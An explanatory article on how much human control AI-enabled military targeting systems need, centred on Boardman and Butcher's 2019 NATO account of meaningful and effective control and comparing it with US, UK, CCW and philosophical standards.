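# Appropriate human involvement in AI-enabled military decisions: meaningful control and its cost in system performance

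## Where people take part in military decisions made with AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find possible targets, plan operations and, in some weapons, attack without a further human command. Most governments hold that people must stay in control of such systems, but they disagree about what control means and how much each system needs. A person who checks a machine's output can catch a mistake before it kills someone, but checking takes time and people make mistakes too. In 2019 Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, proposed that control should be "appropriate", meaning that it should satisfy law and morality and also help the system do its job. Human involvement here means any part people play in what a system does, from designing it and setting its limits to approving a single shot.

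### One decision, from sensor to review

Suppose a NATO force is at war and the enemy has parked a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a village. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reconstructs the targeting procedure NATO would use, based on its doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. The procedure begins before any sensor detects the launcher. NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles, and passes them to a commander along with any restrictions. People do this part almost entirely without AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes AI support for such high-level aims as mostly an aspiration so far.

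Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted calls produce far more data than analysts can get through, and software increasingly merges it for them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. According to Palantir, it can also alert operators when a condition they have defined is met. People decide where to point the sensors and what should set off an alert.

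Detection means noticing that something is there. For example, an image-recognition model might mark a shape under the trees as a probable launcher, and an analyst then checks the image. The analyst can reject a false alarm but can do nothing about a launcher the model failed to mark. Similarly, Blanchard and Bruun write that target-ranking software affects which candidates the user sees and concentrates on.

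Identification is harder, because the shape may be a decoy, a wreck or a piece of farm machinery. AI can compare it with radio emissions and earlier movements. If the possible target is a person, software can compare that person's habits with those of people already under suspicion. NATO staff then "vet" the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the object does for the enemy what the staff think it does. They also "validate" it by asking whether destroying the launcher would serve the commander's aims, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and what would happen if they left the launcher alone.

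Planners next match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Computers have helped with both for years. Ekelhof mentions one program that predicts the effects of weapons and another, DCiDE, that estimates collateral damage. AI products are now also meant to help choose the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for this, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. Planners can take the suggestion, pick a smaller bomb, or wait until the road is empty.

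A commander hears from intelligence staff, a legal adviser and others, then accepts the target, rejects it or suspends it until better information arrives. Software can rank the list of targets. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally work on "deliberate" targets 72 to 96 hours ahead. If a mobile launcher turns up unexpectedly and is about to drive off, staff may have only minutes to complete "dynamic" targeting, which has essentially the same steps. For planned missions, the commander passes the authority to engage to the crew after approving the target.

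During the engagement, AI can track the launcher as it moves and help guide the munition to it. The crew can confirm that the launcher is still there and hold fire if they see that villagers have gathered around it. Afterwards, software can estimate the damage by comparing images from before and after the strike. People have to judge whether the attack was lawful and whether it achieved anything. Sometimes they have to visit the site to do so, because civilian casualties may not be visible from the air. Their findings inform the next round of planning.

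In real operations, the steps in this sequence overlap and sometimes return to earlier ones. But Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff arguably do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so most of the human judgement in the launcher's case comes well before anyone uses a weapon.

### What the law asks of the people involved

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, imposes three duties that bear on these steps. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected concrete military advantage. Precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body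 of law, explains the rules as an attempt to limit harm to people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting.

In a strike on the launcher, distinction matters most at identification and proportionality at planning and approval, while precautions continue until the moment of firing. A machine can help with each. It can estimate, for example, that four civilians would die, though Ekelhof stresses that such figures are only estimates. The commander still has to judge whether four deaths are excessive for one launcher.

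### Decision support systems and autonomous weapon systems

Most of the AI in the launcher example is decision support software, which gathers or sorts information or makes recommendations, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) simplifies this process to a chain in which sensors produce data, a computer analyses it and the weapon applies force, with no person in between.

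Autonomous weapons need not be new, or even contain AI. Some writers count landmines among them. The American Phalanx gun, the American Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome all have modes in which they find, track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Using AI does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that AI may perform one, some or all of a weapon's functions, and people perform the rest.

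Human control matters for both autonomous weapons and decision support systems because an error in either can kill. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for temporary command centres and may label a peaceful gathering as enemy activity if its training data reflect local religious or cultural practices poorly. An officer who knows the area might see the error at once, but a tired one with a queue of similar alerts might not. People also have some tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. With decision support, a great deal therefore depends on whether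 users can challenge or disregard the output, while with an autonomous weapon more depends on what they decided before launch.

A system can move between the two categories during a single day's operations. When the Patriot is in manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a detected target. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system has to be classified by how a force uses it, not by its hardware alone.

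### In, on and off the loop

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, applied a three-way version to weapons in 2012. A person *in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* watches the system and can intervene. A system is *off the loop* (or "out of the loop") when no person takes part while it acts.

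Officials constantly use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". In 2020 the American general Terrence O'Shaughnessy told a Senate committee that some systems should move from the first to the second so that decisions could keep up with events. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should drop the terms. One objection is that a person's place depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises in military cases, such as when a fighter pilot gives a robotic wingman a task and the wingman works out how to do it. Some would put the pilot on the loop, whereas Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has treated a person who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also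 objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of the person's contribution, and that they draw attention away from everything people did earlier.

People can exercise considerable control before a system acts, by limiting the place, the time, the type of target and the behaviour they permit. This is called prior control. Israel's Harpy NG, for instance, can circle an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars with no further command. It is off the loop, but people have chosen the area, the hours and the kind of target. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that states may lawfully use such weapons in many situations, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that people decide when and how to employ the weapon in the conditions of the moment. That last condition is difficult to meet because a family could take shelter beside the radar during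 those nine hours, and the planner who chose the area cannot foresee everything that will enter it.

Engineers have tried to define the human role more exactly. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision. At level 5, roughly "in the loop", the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, roughly "on the loop", the computer selects an action and notifies the person in time to stop it. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

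A ten-step scale is finer than a three-step one, but it still has only one dimension, which does not suit the launcher example. Detection there might run at a high level while approval stays at a low one, so a single number for the whole system would average unlike things. The scale also leaves out prior control and does not measure the quality of human involvement. Level 5 applies equally to an officer who has an hour and the original imagery and to one who has ten seconds and a red box on a screen.

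Placing systems on a single line from human control to full automation also makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers can aim for high levels of both. For example, a highly automated drone can hold its own altitude and keep its camera fixed on a vehicle, which frees its crew to focus on what is in the vehicle. High levels of both are harder to achieve in target selection. If the weapon picks the target, people can control that choice only by setting limits beforehand or by interrupting the weapon, however good their display is.

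### The phrase "meaningful human control"

Much of the appeal of the phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the fact that a person can be present when a decision is made without influencing it. Article 36, a British campaign group, made the phrase central to the debate through a series of papers, beginning in 2013, that called for such control over individual attacks. In 2014 governments began expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Many delegations took up the idea, partly because it let them discuss what people should do without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means.

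For the 2016 meeting, Heather Roff wrote a briefing with Richard Moyes of Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which derives the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. This is nominal human control, in which someone is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. The word "meaningful" was mainly a sign that governments still had to define the standard, which they have found hard. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) reports wide agreement that control must amount to more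 than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, and a continuing struggle over what else it must include.

### What counts as performance

Any claim that human control reduces system performance needs a definition of performance, which here means how well people and machine do the task together. It has four parts. Speed is the time from information to action. Accuracy is how often the system gets the answer right, which for targeting includes not attacking the wrong things. Throughput is the number of cases it can handle in a given period. Resilience is how well it keeps working when conditions change, such as when the enemy jams a radio link or uses decoys that nobody has seen before.

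One experienced targeting professional told Ekelhof that more time had not always brought greater success, but that nearly any American or NATO planner would still welcome it. Handling more targets can conflict with handling them accurately. An analyst who spends half an hour on each candidate target reviews sixteen in an eight-hour shift. If software produces two hundred candidates and the analyst must review them all, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The force has then handled many more cases, but whether it has handled them as accurately depends on how good the software was to begin with.

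One kind of resilience can undermine another. An autonomous weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams communications, which is one of the main reasons militaries want it. But Blanchard and Bruun note that AI systems are prone to fail in surroundings their designers did not anticipate. If this happens while communications are jammed, no operator can see the failure or call the weapon back.

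## Boardman and Butcher's account of appropriate control

Boardman and Butcher's 2019 paper, *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems*, reports twelve months of work by a NATO exploratory team, a small group of specialists who look into a subject before NATO commits to longer research on it. The team, HFM-ET-178, tried to work out what "meaningful human control" over AI could mean in practice. A second NATO group then continued the work for about four years. Boardman and McNeish's 2024 follow-up, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, lists the paper under 2017, but that must be a mistake because the paper cites sources from 2019.

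Until then, most writing on meaningful human control had been about autonomous weapons. Boardman and Butcher extended the question to planning, intelligence and decision support. We can ask whether a person should approve each attack by a weapon, but a planning tool has no comparable moment for approval because it influences decisions in many small ways, such as which options it displays and in what order. An account of control that also fits planning tools therefore has to be more general.

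### Six dimensions of control

Boardman and Butcher break control down into six dimensions. A person can have more or less of each, and the amount can change during an operation.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which a person can choose among all the courses of action available. It ranges from being able only to accept what the machine offers to being able to take any course of action, including one the machine never suggested. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), whose lead author co-chaired the exploratory team, retells an American colonel's account of a typical situation in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters shoot at soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, approach the building and aim at the fighters directly,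 or withdraw.

Boardman and Butcher name four kinds of limit on freedom of choice: direct, indirect, cultural and workload. Suppose an officer in a firefight uses a planning tool to choose between a strike, an assault and withdrawal. The tool would limit the officer directly if it left out withdrawal, and indirectly if it listed all three options but put the strike at the top, in green, with a high score. The limit would be cultural if officers in that unit had to justify overruling the software but not following it. Workload could limit the officer if managing five other firefights left no attention for anything below the first option. An inspector who checked only which options the software permits would find the direct limit but miss the other three.

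A person also needs some ability to affect what the system does. This ability ranges from none, where the operator can only watch, to high, where the operator can redirect, restrict or stop the system whenever necessary. Control exercised in advance also counts. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention an intelligent naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular ship. The crew must choose that ship before laying the mine.

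Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws on Boardman and Butcher for a legal framework and gives more examples of advance settings. A commander could forbid certain munitions, stop the system from learning in the field, or order it to hold fire until something fires at it. These settings are available only if the designers included them. If a lawful attack would need a setting they left out, the commander's only remaining control is to decide not to deploy the weapon.

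The third dimension, time, has to cover everything a person does before an intervention can work, from taking in the information to acting on the system. A staff officer reviewing next week's air plan has days. Someone supervising a defence against hypersonic missiles may have no usable time, because the missile arrives before anyone can make sense of the alert. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that people who exercise prior control, by deciding earlier, can deliberate for longer but know less about the circumstances in which the system will act. They also warn against handing someone a decision without the time to make it. If a self-driving car on a motorway suddenly gives control back to its driver in a difficult situation, the driver becomes the scapegoat for a fault in the design. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs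 the force of a crash.

Understanding of the situation means having an accurate enough picture of events to make an informed choice. A commander may know who is in the target area now, or may be relying on a picture that is hours old or wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they put eight soldiers on a treadmill in a virtual town. The soldiers took part in a search and rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots after an explosion in a block of flats. They said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Eight people's impressions of a simulation cannot establish how much information soldiers need, but they illustrate how a person can lose some control over a robot even when the robot and its controls have not changed.

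The operator also needs to understand the system, which means knowing where its information came from, how good that information is, and why it made a particular recommendation. An analyst who sees only a "hostile" label on a vehicle, for example, wouldn't know that the label rests on a single radio intercept from yesterday. Kwik repeats a famous, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network whose users knew it could tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks with high accuracy, but didn't know it was relying on whether the sky was cloudy or sunny.

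Designers can try to help by having the system explain itself. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with experienced ambulance nurses, who worked with a software agent in a simulated pandemic to assign patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home. The nurses hardly used the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. The researchers suspect time pressure or too much trust in the agent. If time pressure was the reason, a shortage of time cancelled an improvement in another dimension, the nurses' understanding of the agent.

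The last dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances and how its surroundings will affect it. Kwik compares this with artillery, where an officer who cannot allow for the effect of wind on a mortar round is a bad commander. A competent artillery officer is near the upper extreme of this dimension. An operator who sends an adaptive drone into a city under heavy jamming, and can only hope it behaves as intended, is near the lower extreme. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that systems following pre-programmed instructions usually behave the same way each time, whereas systems that adapt to their surroundings are harder to predict and therefore to control. Boardman and Butcher recommend training, since practice with a system helps users anticipate what it will do, though this works less well if the system keeps learning after the training ends.

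### The working description

Boardman and Butcher also offer a working description of control, in which people can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want, now or in the future. Boardman and McNeish credit this description to the second NATO group, but van der Waa and colleagues had already attributed it to the exploratory team in 2021.

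The description covers all six dimensions. To be "informed", a person must understand the situation and the system and be able to predict what the system will do. "Choices" requires freedom of choice, "sufficient time" is the time dimension, and "influence" is the ability to affect the system. Van der Waa and colleagues add that the description applies to very different timescales, from an operator intervening within seconds to designers or mission planners making choices months ahead.

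The description covers a person's capacity to control a system and does not require them to choose well. A commander who fully understands the situation, has ample time to think, and deliberately orders an unlawful attack on a hospital satisfies it. Boardman and Butcher bring in law and morality only when they discuss the reasons for wanting people involved.

### Meaningful and effective control

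Boardman and Butcher give two sets of reasons for human control and treat each as a component of it. *Meaningful human control* is the legal and ethical component. The legal reasons are that armed forces must comply with international humanitarian law and be accountable for their operations. The moral reason is that military decisions need an ethical basis. The legal and moral reasons both apply to operations in the information domain as well as physical attacks.

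*Effective human control* concerns results. Boardman and Butcher expect people and machines working towards a shared goal to do better than either would alone. They think human involvement can improve a system's performance and make it more resilient by reducing risks and unwanted outcomes.

One action can serve both components. If an operator realises that a supposed missile launcher is a farm lorry, the force saves a missile and avoids an unlawful attack. Other actions mainly serve one component. A commander's signature on a strike order helps establish who is responsible but does not make the missile more accurate. A technician who adjusts a radar filter every hour may improve detection a good deal without making any moral judgement about the targets.

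The expectation that people and machines do better together is an empirical claim that may hold for some tasks but not others. Where a machine does better alone, most of the case for effective control disappears, although it may still be worth keeping a person involved in case conditions change. Any other reason for keeping someone involved would have to be legal or moral.

Appropriate human control is the degree and kind of control that fits a particular system and situation when both components are considered together. Boardman and Butcher think it has to be dynamic, even within a single operation, because the operational environment and the command structure can change, and some AI systems adapt as they run.

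### Too little involvement and too much

Boardman and Butcher warn against pursuing either component alone. Designers who concentrate on performance may reduce meaningful control without intending to. For example, a team might judge a targeting tool by the time between detection and approval. It shortens that time by dropping a confirmation screen, and later by replacing the original imagery with a summary. An officer still approves every target but has less control over the decision, even though nobody decided to reduce it.

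Boardman and Butcher argue that excessive human involvement in some decisions can also make operations less effective by causing delay, bias or error. Delays build up when alerts arrive faster than people can clear them. An analyst who has to interpret every image could introduce bias by settling on a theory early and reading later images to fit it. People who repeat the same check for hours lose concentration and make errors.

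Some of the soldiers in the virtual-reality exercise thought meaningful control was important, but not if it increased their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues responded by adding a requirement to limit communication between soldiers and robots, and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. The soldiers were expressing a preference, so their comments do not show that frequent approvals would have made the mission go worse.

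Boardman and Butcher's own dimensions imply that, beyond some point, more involvement reduces meaningful control as well as performance. They count workload as a limit on freedom of choice, and every extra approval leaves less time for the rest. The two warnings therefore don't describe a single scale with control at one end and performance at the other. For example, one officer might have to confirm four hundred changes to drone routes each day, ten of which pass over a village, while a second officer sees only those ten. The first officer is far more involved but probably has less control over the flights over the village.

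### Gaps in the account

The paper is inconsistent about whether performance is part of meaningful or effective control. In the abstract, Boardman and Butcher describe meaningful human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that "enable the best possible operational outcomes", but in the body they treat performance as part of effective control. Boardman and McNeish later quote the abstract's phrase as a description of human control in general, which fits the body much better.

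The inconsistency matters when human involvement makes results worse. Suppose a ship's air defences stop 95 percent of incoming missiles when they fire automatically and 85 percent when an officer has to approve each shot. On the abstract's wording, the approval step does not enable the best possible outcomes, so it arguably does not count as meaningful control and the navy loses nothing by removing it. On the body's wording, the step could be meaningful but ineffective, and removing it would be a legal or moral loss. The "best possible" outcomes could be read as already including lawful and moral ones, but that reading works only if somebody has worked out how to weigh lawfulness against interceptions, which is the hard part.

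Boardman and Butcher also offer no way to measure control. An arrangement that is better than another on all six dimensions presumably gives people more control. But their account gives no way to rank a crew that has ten minutes per decision and understands the software poorly against one that has thirty seconds and understands it thoroughly. Averaging scores on the six dimensions would not work either, because a zero on one can leave an operator without control, whatever the other scores. For example, an operator who knows everything about a torpedo and can predict its path exactly, but cannot change its course, has no control over it after launch.

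Some lawyers think that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Kwik quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda, who argue that full freedom to decide whether to use a weapon may fully compensate for an inability to understand its possible effects. This is persuasive if the commander responds to the uncertainty by not using the weapon, but much less so if the commander uses it anyway, because the people near the target then face effects that nobody understood.

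Boardman and Butcher present the dimensions as matters of degree, but two of them require "sufficient" understanding, and the time dimension depends on whether the person has enough time. "Sufficient" implies a threshold, and Boardman and Butcher do not say where it lies. An hour might be enough to check whether a building is a barracks but not to judge whether an attack on it would be proportionate.

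Two years after the paper, van der Waa and colleagues still found very few, if any, practical measures of meaningful control, so they proposed three. The first is how much control people feel they have, measured through questionnaires and interviews. The second and third compare the human-machine team's behaviour with official ethical guidelines and with the human members' own moral values, respectively. In 2023 van Diggelen and colleagues kept the measures of felt control and personal values but replaced compliance with guidelines with "moral ability", meaning whether the decision maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. This change brought the measures closer to the six dimensions.

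Felt control is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be misleading. The nurses in the triage simulation felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. Boardman and Butcher's six dimensions don't include the speed of feedback, so someone could score well on all of them and still feel powerless. The reverse is more worrying in a military setting, because an officer who gets instant confirmation of each strike may feel in control while understanding very little about the targets.

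Boardman and Butcher's warnings about delay, bias and error are plausible, but their paper contains no experiment. They did not compare systems with more and less human involvement to see how often these problems occur or how serious they are. Their account makes such a comparison easier to design because it separates factors that an experimenter could vary one at a time, such as the time available and the operator's knowledge of the system.

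The largest gap is that Boardman and Butcher give no rule for cases where meaningful and effective control conflict. Such a rule might set a minimum of meaningful control that no gain in performance could override, or it might allow trade-offs between the two. They list how to set the appropriate level of control as an open research question and name factors they expect to matter: the tempo of the operation, trust in the system, the consequences of its actions, the acceptable level of risk, and the benefit of using it.

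These factors can conflict. Goalkeeper is a naval gun that shoots down missiles and has an autonomous mode. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use this mode only in a well-defined setting, where the ship is in open water, the incoming missiles are fast and easy to identify, and debris is less likely to hurt anyone. The high tempo and the benefit of saving the ship both favour automatic fire, and the likely consequences of a mistake are limited. In a busy harbour, a missile would arrive just as quickly and saving the ship would matter just as much, but a mistake could kill people on shore or in a passing aircraft. The factors explain why the harbour is the harder case, but they don't settle whether the captain should leave the automatic mode on there.

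Trust is an awkward factor because it may be a good reason for less supervision when the gun has performed well in similar conditions, but it is a reason for more when the crew trusts the gun beyond what its record justifies. Acceptable risk raises the question of who has to accept it, since the crew might accept a risk that people living beside the harbour would refuse.

### How later authors have read the paper

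Liu and Xu (2025) give the most detailed recent reading of Boardman and Butcher's account in *Human-controllable AI*, a general survey of meaningful human control that covers medicine and self-driving cars as well as weapons. Like van der Waa and colleagues, they treat the working description as a definition of meaningful human control. This is understandable given Boardman and Butcher's abstract, but the resulting definition mentions neither law nor morality, so Liu and Xu have to add them separately.

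Liu and Xu also change the relationship between the two components by treating meaningful control as strategic guidance at the "macro" level and effective control as its practical execution at the "micro" level. Boardman and Butcher distinguish the components by purpose, and either purpose can arise at any level. A soldier who refuses to fire because a figure on the screen might be a child exercises meaningful control over a single shot. A general who decides how many analysts should watch each drone feed may be thinking only about performance, though the decision covers a whole campaign.

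This change makes the conflict between the components harder to see. If effective control is the way to put meaningful control into practice, then making control more effective also makes it better at achieving its legal and moral aims. Liu and Xu repeat the warning that a focus on performance may erode meaningful control, but their macro and micro levels do not explain how. They also write that too much user input harms "business efficiency", whereas Boardman and Butcher were concerned with operational effectiveness. A slow approval may cost a company money, but in air defence it may lead to the loss of the ship. Liu and Xu also describe the exploratory team as European, although it had American members and an American co-chair.

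Unlike Boardman and Butcher, Liu and Xu recommend elsewhere in their survey that in high-risk uses, including autonomous weapons, AI should only support a person who makes the final decision. This rule is clear and easy to check, but it fixes the form of human involvement before anyone has looked at the situation. Applied strictly, it would rule out Goalkeeper's automatic mode even in open water.

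Kwik draws on a different part of the 2019 paper, its material on informed choice, training, transparency and timely intervention. Kwik combined this with official statements, policy papers and other academic work from 2013 to 2021 into a framework with five elements: awareness, the choice of weapon, control over the context of its use, prediction, and accountability. Performance is not one of the five, which makes sense in a framework meant for analysing a commander's legal duties. But a lawyer who knew the 2019 paper only through Kwik might not realise that Boardman and Butcher were also worried about too much human involvement.

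Accounts differ even on whether "appropriate" control includes "meaningful" control. *Principles into Practice*, a tool for discussing military ethics developed with Boardman and Butcher's own laboratory, presents them as two contrasting ideas, so a force could apparently choose one or the other. In Boardman and Butcher's 2019 paper, anyone deciding on appropriate control has to consider two things, one of which is meaningful control, so a force cannot use the word "appropriate" to avoid the legal and moral questions.

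In later work, Boardman and McNeish keep the two components, repeating that people take part in AI systems for legal and ethical reasons and to make operations effective. They rework the six dimensions as draft system requirements and leave each project to decide what counts as sufficient. They conclude that no single approach to human involvement will suit every military use of AI.

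## How "appropriate" compares with other standards of human control

The U.S. Department of Defense used the word "appropriate" before Boardman and Butcher did. The word has been in its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the British Ministry of Defence chose "context-appropriate" in 2022. American policy requires appropriate human *judgement* and British policy requires appropriate human *involvement*, whereas campaigners and many other governments want human *control*. The noun matters at least as much as the adjective, because a person can have control without using any judgement, or judge a situation correctly without being able to change it. A technician who loads the maps is involved but does neither.

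### Judgement, involvement and control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) This rule covers what the design makes possible, while other clauses require the people who authorise or operate the weapons to take care and obey the law of war. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

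The United States explained its choice of words in 2018 in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. American officials prefer the flexible word "appropriate" because they think the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. They prefer "judgement" to "control" because an operator can control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike the weapon recommends.

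The example treats control as roughly the power to start or stop a strike. The same operator has little control as Boardman and Butcher describe it, because a reflexive press is not an informed choice. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but there is also a real difference, because a commander can judge well in advance and then be unable to respond to what happens next. Suppose a commander spends a day confirming that only enemy warships are in a strait, then releases a weapon that will search for them for six hours with no radio link. In the fifth hour a ferry arrives. The commander has exercised a good deal of judgement but has no control over what the weapon does to the ferry. Anyone who insists on control over each attack, as Article 36 did, would forbid the launch. The American standard might permit it, depending on how likely a ferry was to arrive and what the reviewers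 thought of that risk.

"Involvement" is the broadest of the three nouns. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which could be supervision while the weapon operates or prior control. The British policy is stricter than the American directive in one way, because it declares a class of weapon unacceptable, while the directive sets rules for design and review but bans no class. It is looser in another, because the directive specifies that commanders and operators must be able to judge the use of force. Read by itself, the British phrase could cover an engineer who sets a weapon's parameters months before it is used and never considers a particular attack.

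The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text is a working draft by the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, Pakistan told the group in September 2025 that judgement means deciding whether an attack would satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions. Control, in this account, is the ability to act on that decision by starting the attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. It also includes setting limits on the weapon's area, duration and targets.

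Pakistan's version would rule out both the reflexive operator, who has control but no judgement, and the commander in the ferry example, who has judgement but not enough control. However, it does not specify how early the control can be exercised. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that the chair had asked governments in May 2025 whether the phrase allowed for indirect control exercised before a system selects its targets. If it does, the commander could argue that choosing the strait and the six hours was enough control.

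### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility rather than from what an operator does at a console. Under this theory, developed by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people control their actions if the process that produces those actions is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

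The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. "System" here includes the people and organisations around the machine. An old-fashioned landmine fails this condition because it explodes under a farmer just as it would under a soldier, even if the people who laid it wanted to stop only enemy infantry.

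The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be able to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if two people each meet only part of it, such as an engineer who understands the software but has no idea where the army will use it, and a general who accepts responsibility for the weapon without understanding it.

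Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack or watch it. A ship's automatic anti-missile gun, used in open water, could satisfy both if it reliably fires only at missiles and the ship's captain knows its limits. The account therefore permits some weapons that a rule requiring human approval for every shot would forbid. It is stricter than that rule in other cases, because a person can approve every shot while the system as a whole fails to respond to the facts that ought to matter.

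Tracking is hard to apply to attacks that could harm civilians. Somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, since a weapon that responded perfectly to a war criminal's wishes would not be under control in the intended sense. The system also has to respond to those reasons, some of which sensors cannot detect. For example, whether four civilian deaths would be excessive for one missile launcher depends on the value of destroying the launcher that day. If the machine cannot take that value into account, a person in the system must, and that person needs enough time and information to do so. In these cases, tracking requires many of the same practical conditions that Boardman and Butcher list.

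### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

All these standards are meant to exclude nominal human control. Control is nominal if a person lacks the time, understanding or means to change an outcome. An officer with an hour to decide and full knowledge of the software still has only nominal control if the "reject" button has no effect until the next software update.

Nominal control is easy to miss because it can produce the same records as real control. A log with an officer's name beside every strike could come from a unit that examined each target carefully or from one that examined none. Approval rates are also ambiguous, since an officer who approves 99 percent of recommendations may be inattentive or may be checking the output of very good software. Control depends on whether the officer would have stopped the bad recommendations.

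In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the moral and legal blame after something goes wrong and so protecting the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, Elish thinks, public accounts focused on the operators' errors and gave less weight to how the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

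A person can have nominal control without becoming a moral crumple zone. If the software works well, nobody looks for someone to blame, and if it works badly, the force may decide that nobody was at fault. But nominal control makes it easy to shift blame onto the operator, whose signature is already on the order. An organisation that wants to seem accountable therefore has an incentive to add an approval step, which is easy and produces a responsible person on paper, rather than give that person real control, which means hiring more staff, accepting fewer targets or redesigning the software.

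Under the tracing condition, responsibility does not trace to an operator who could not have understood what the system was doing. Investigators should look instead at whoever chose the software, set the pace of work or skipped the training. One of these people may meet the condition. If nobody does, the system was not under meaningful control, even if the operator is blamed afterwards.

### Ten seconds to approve a target

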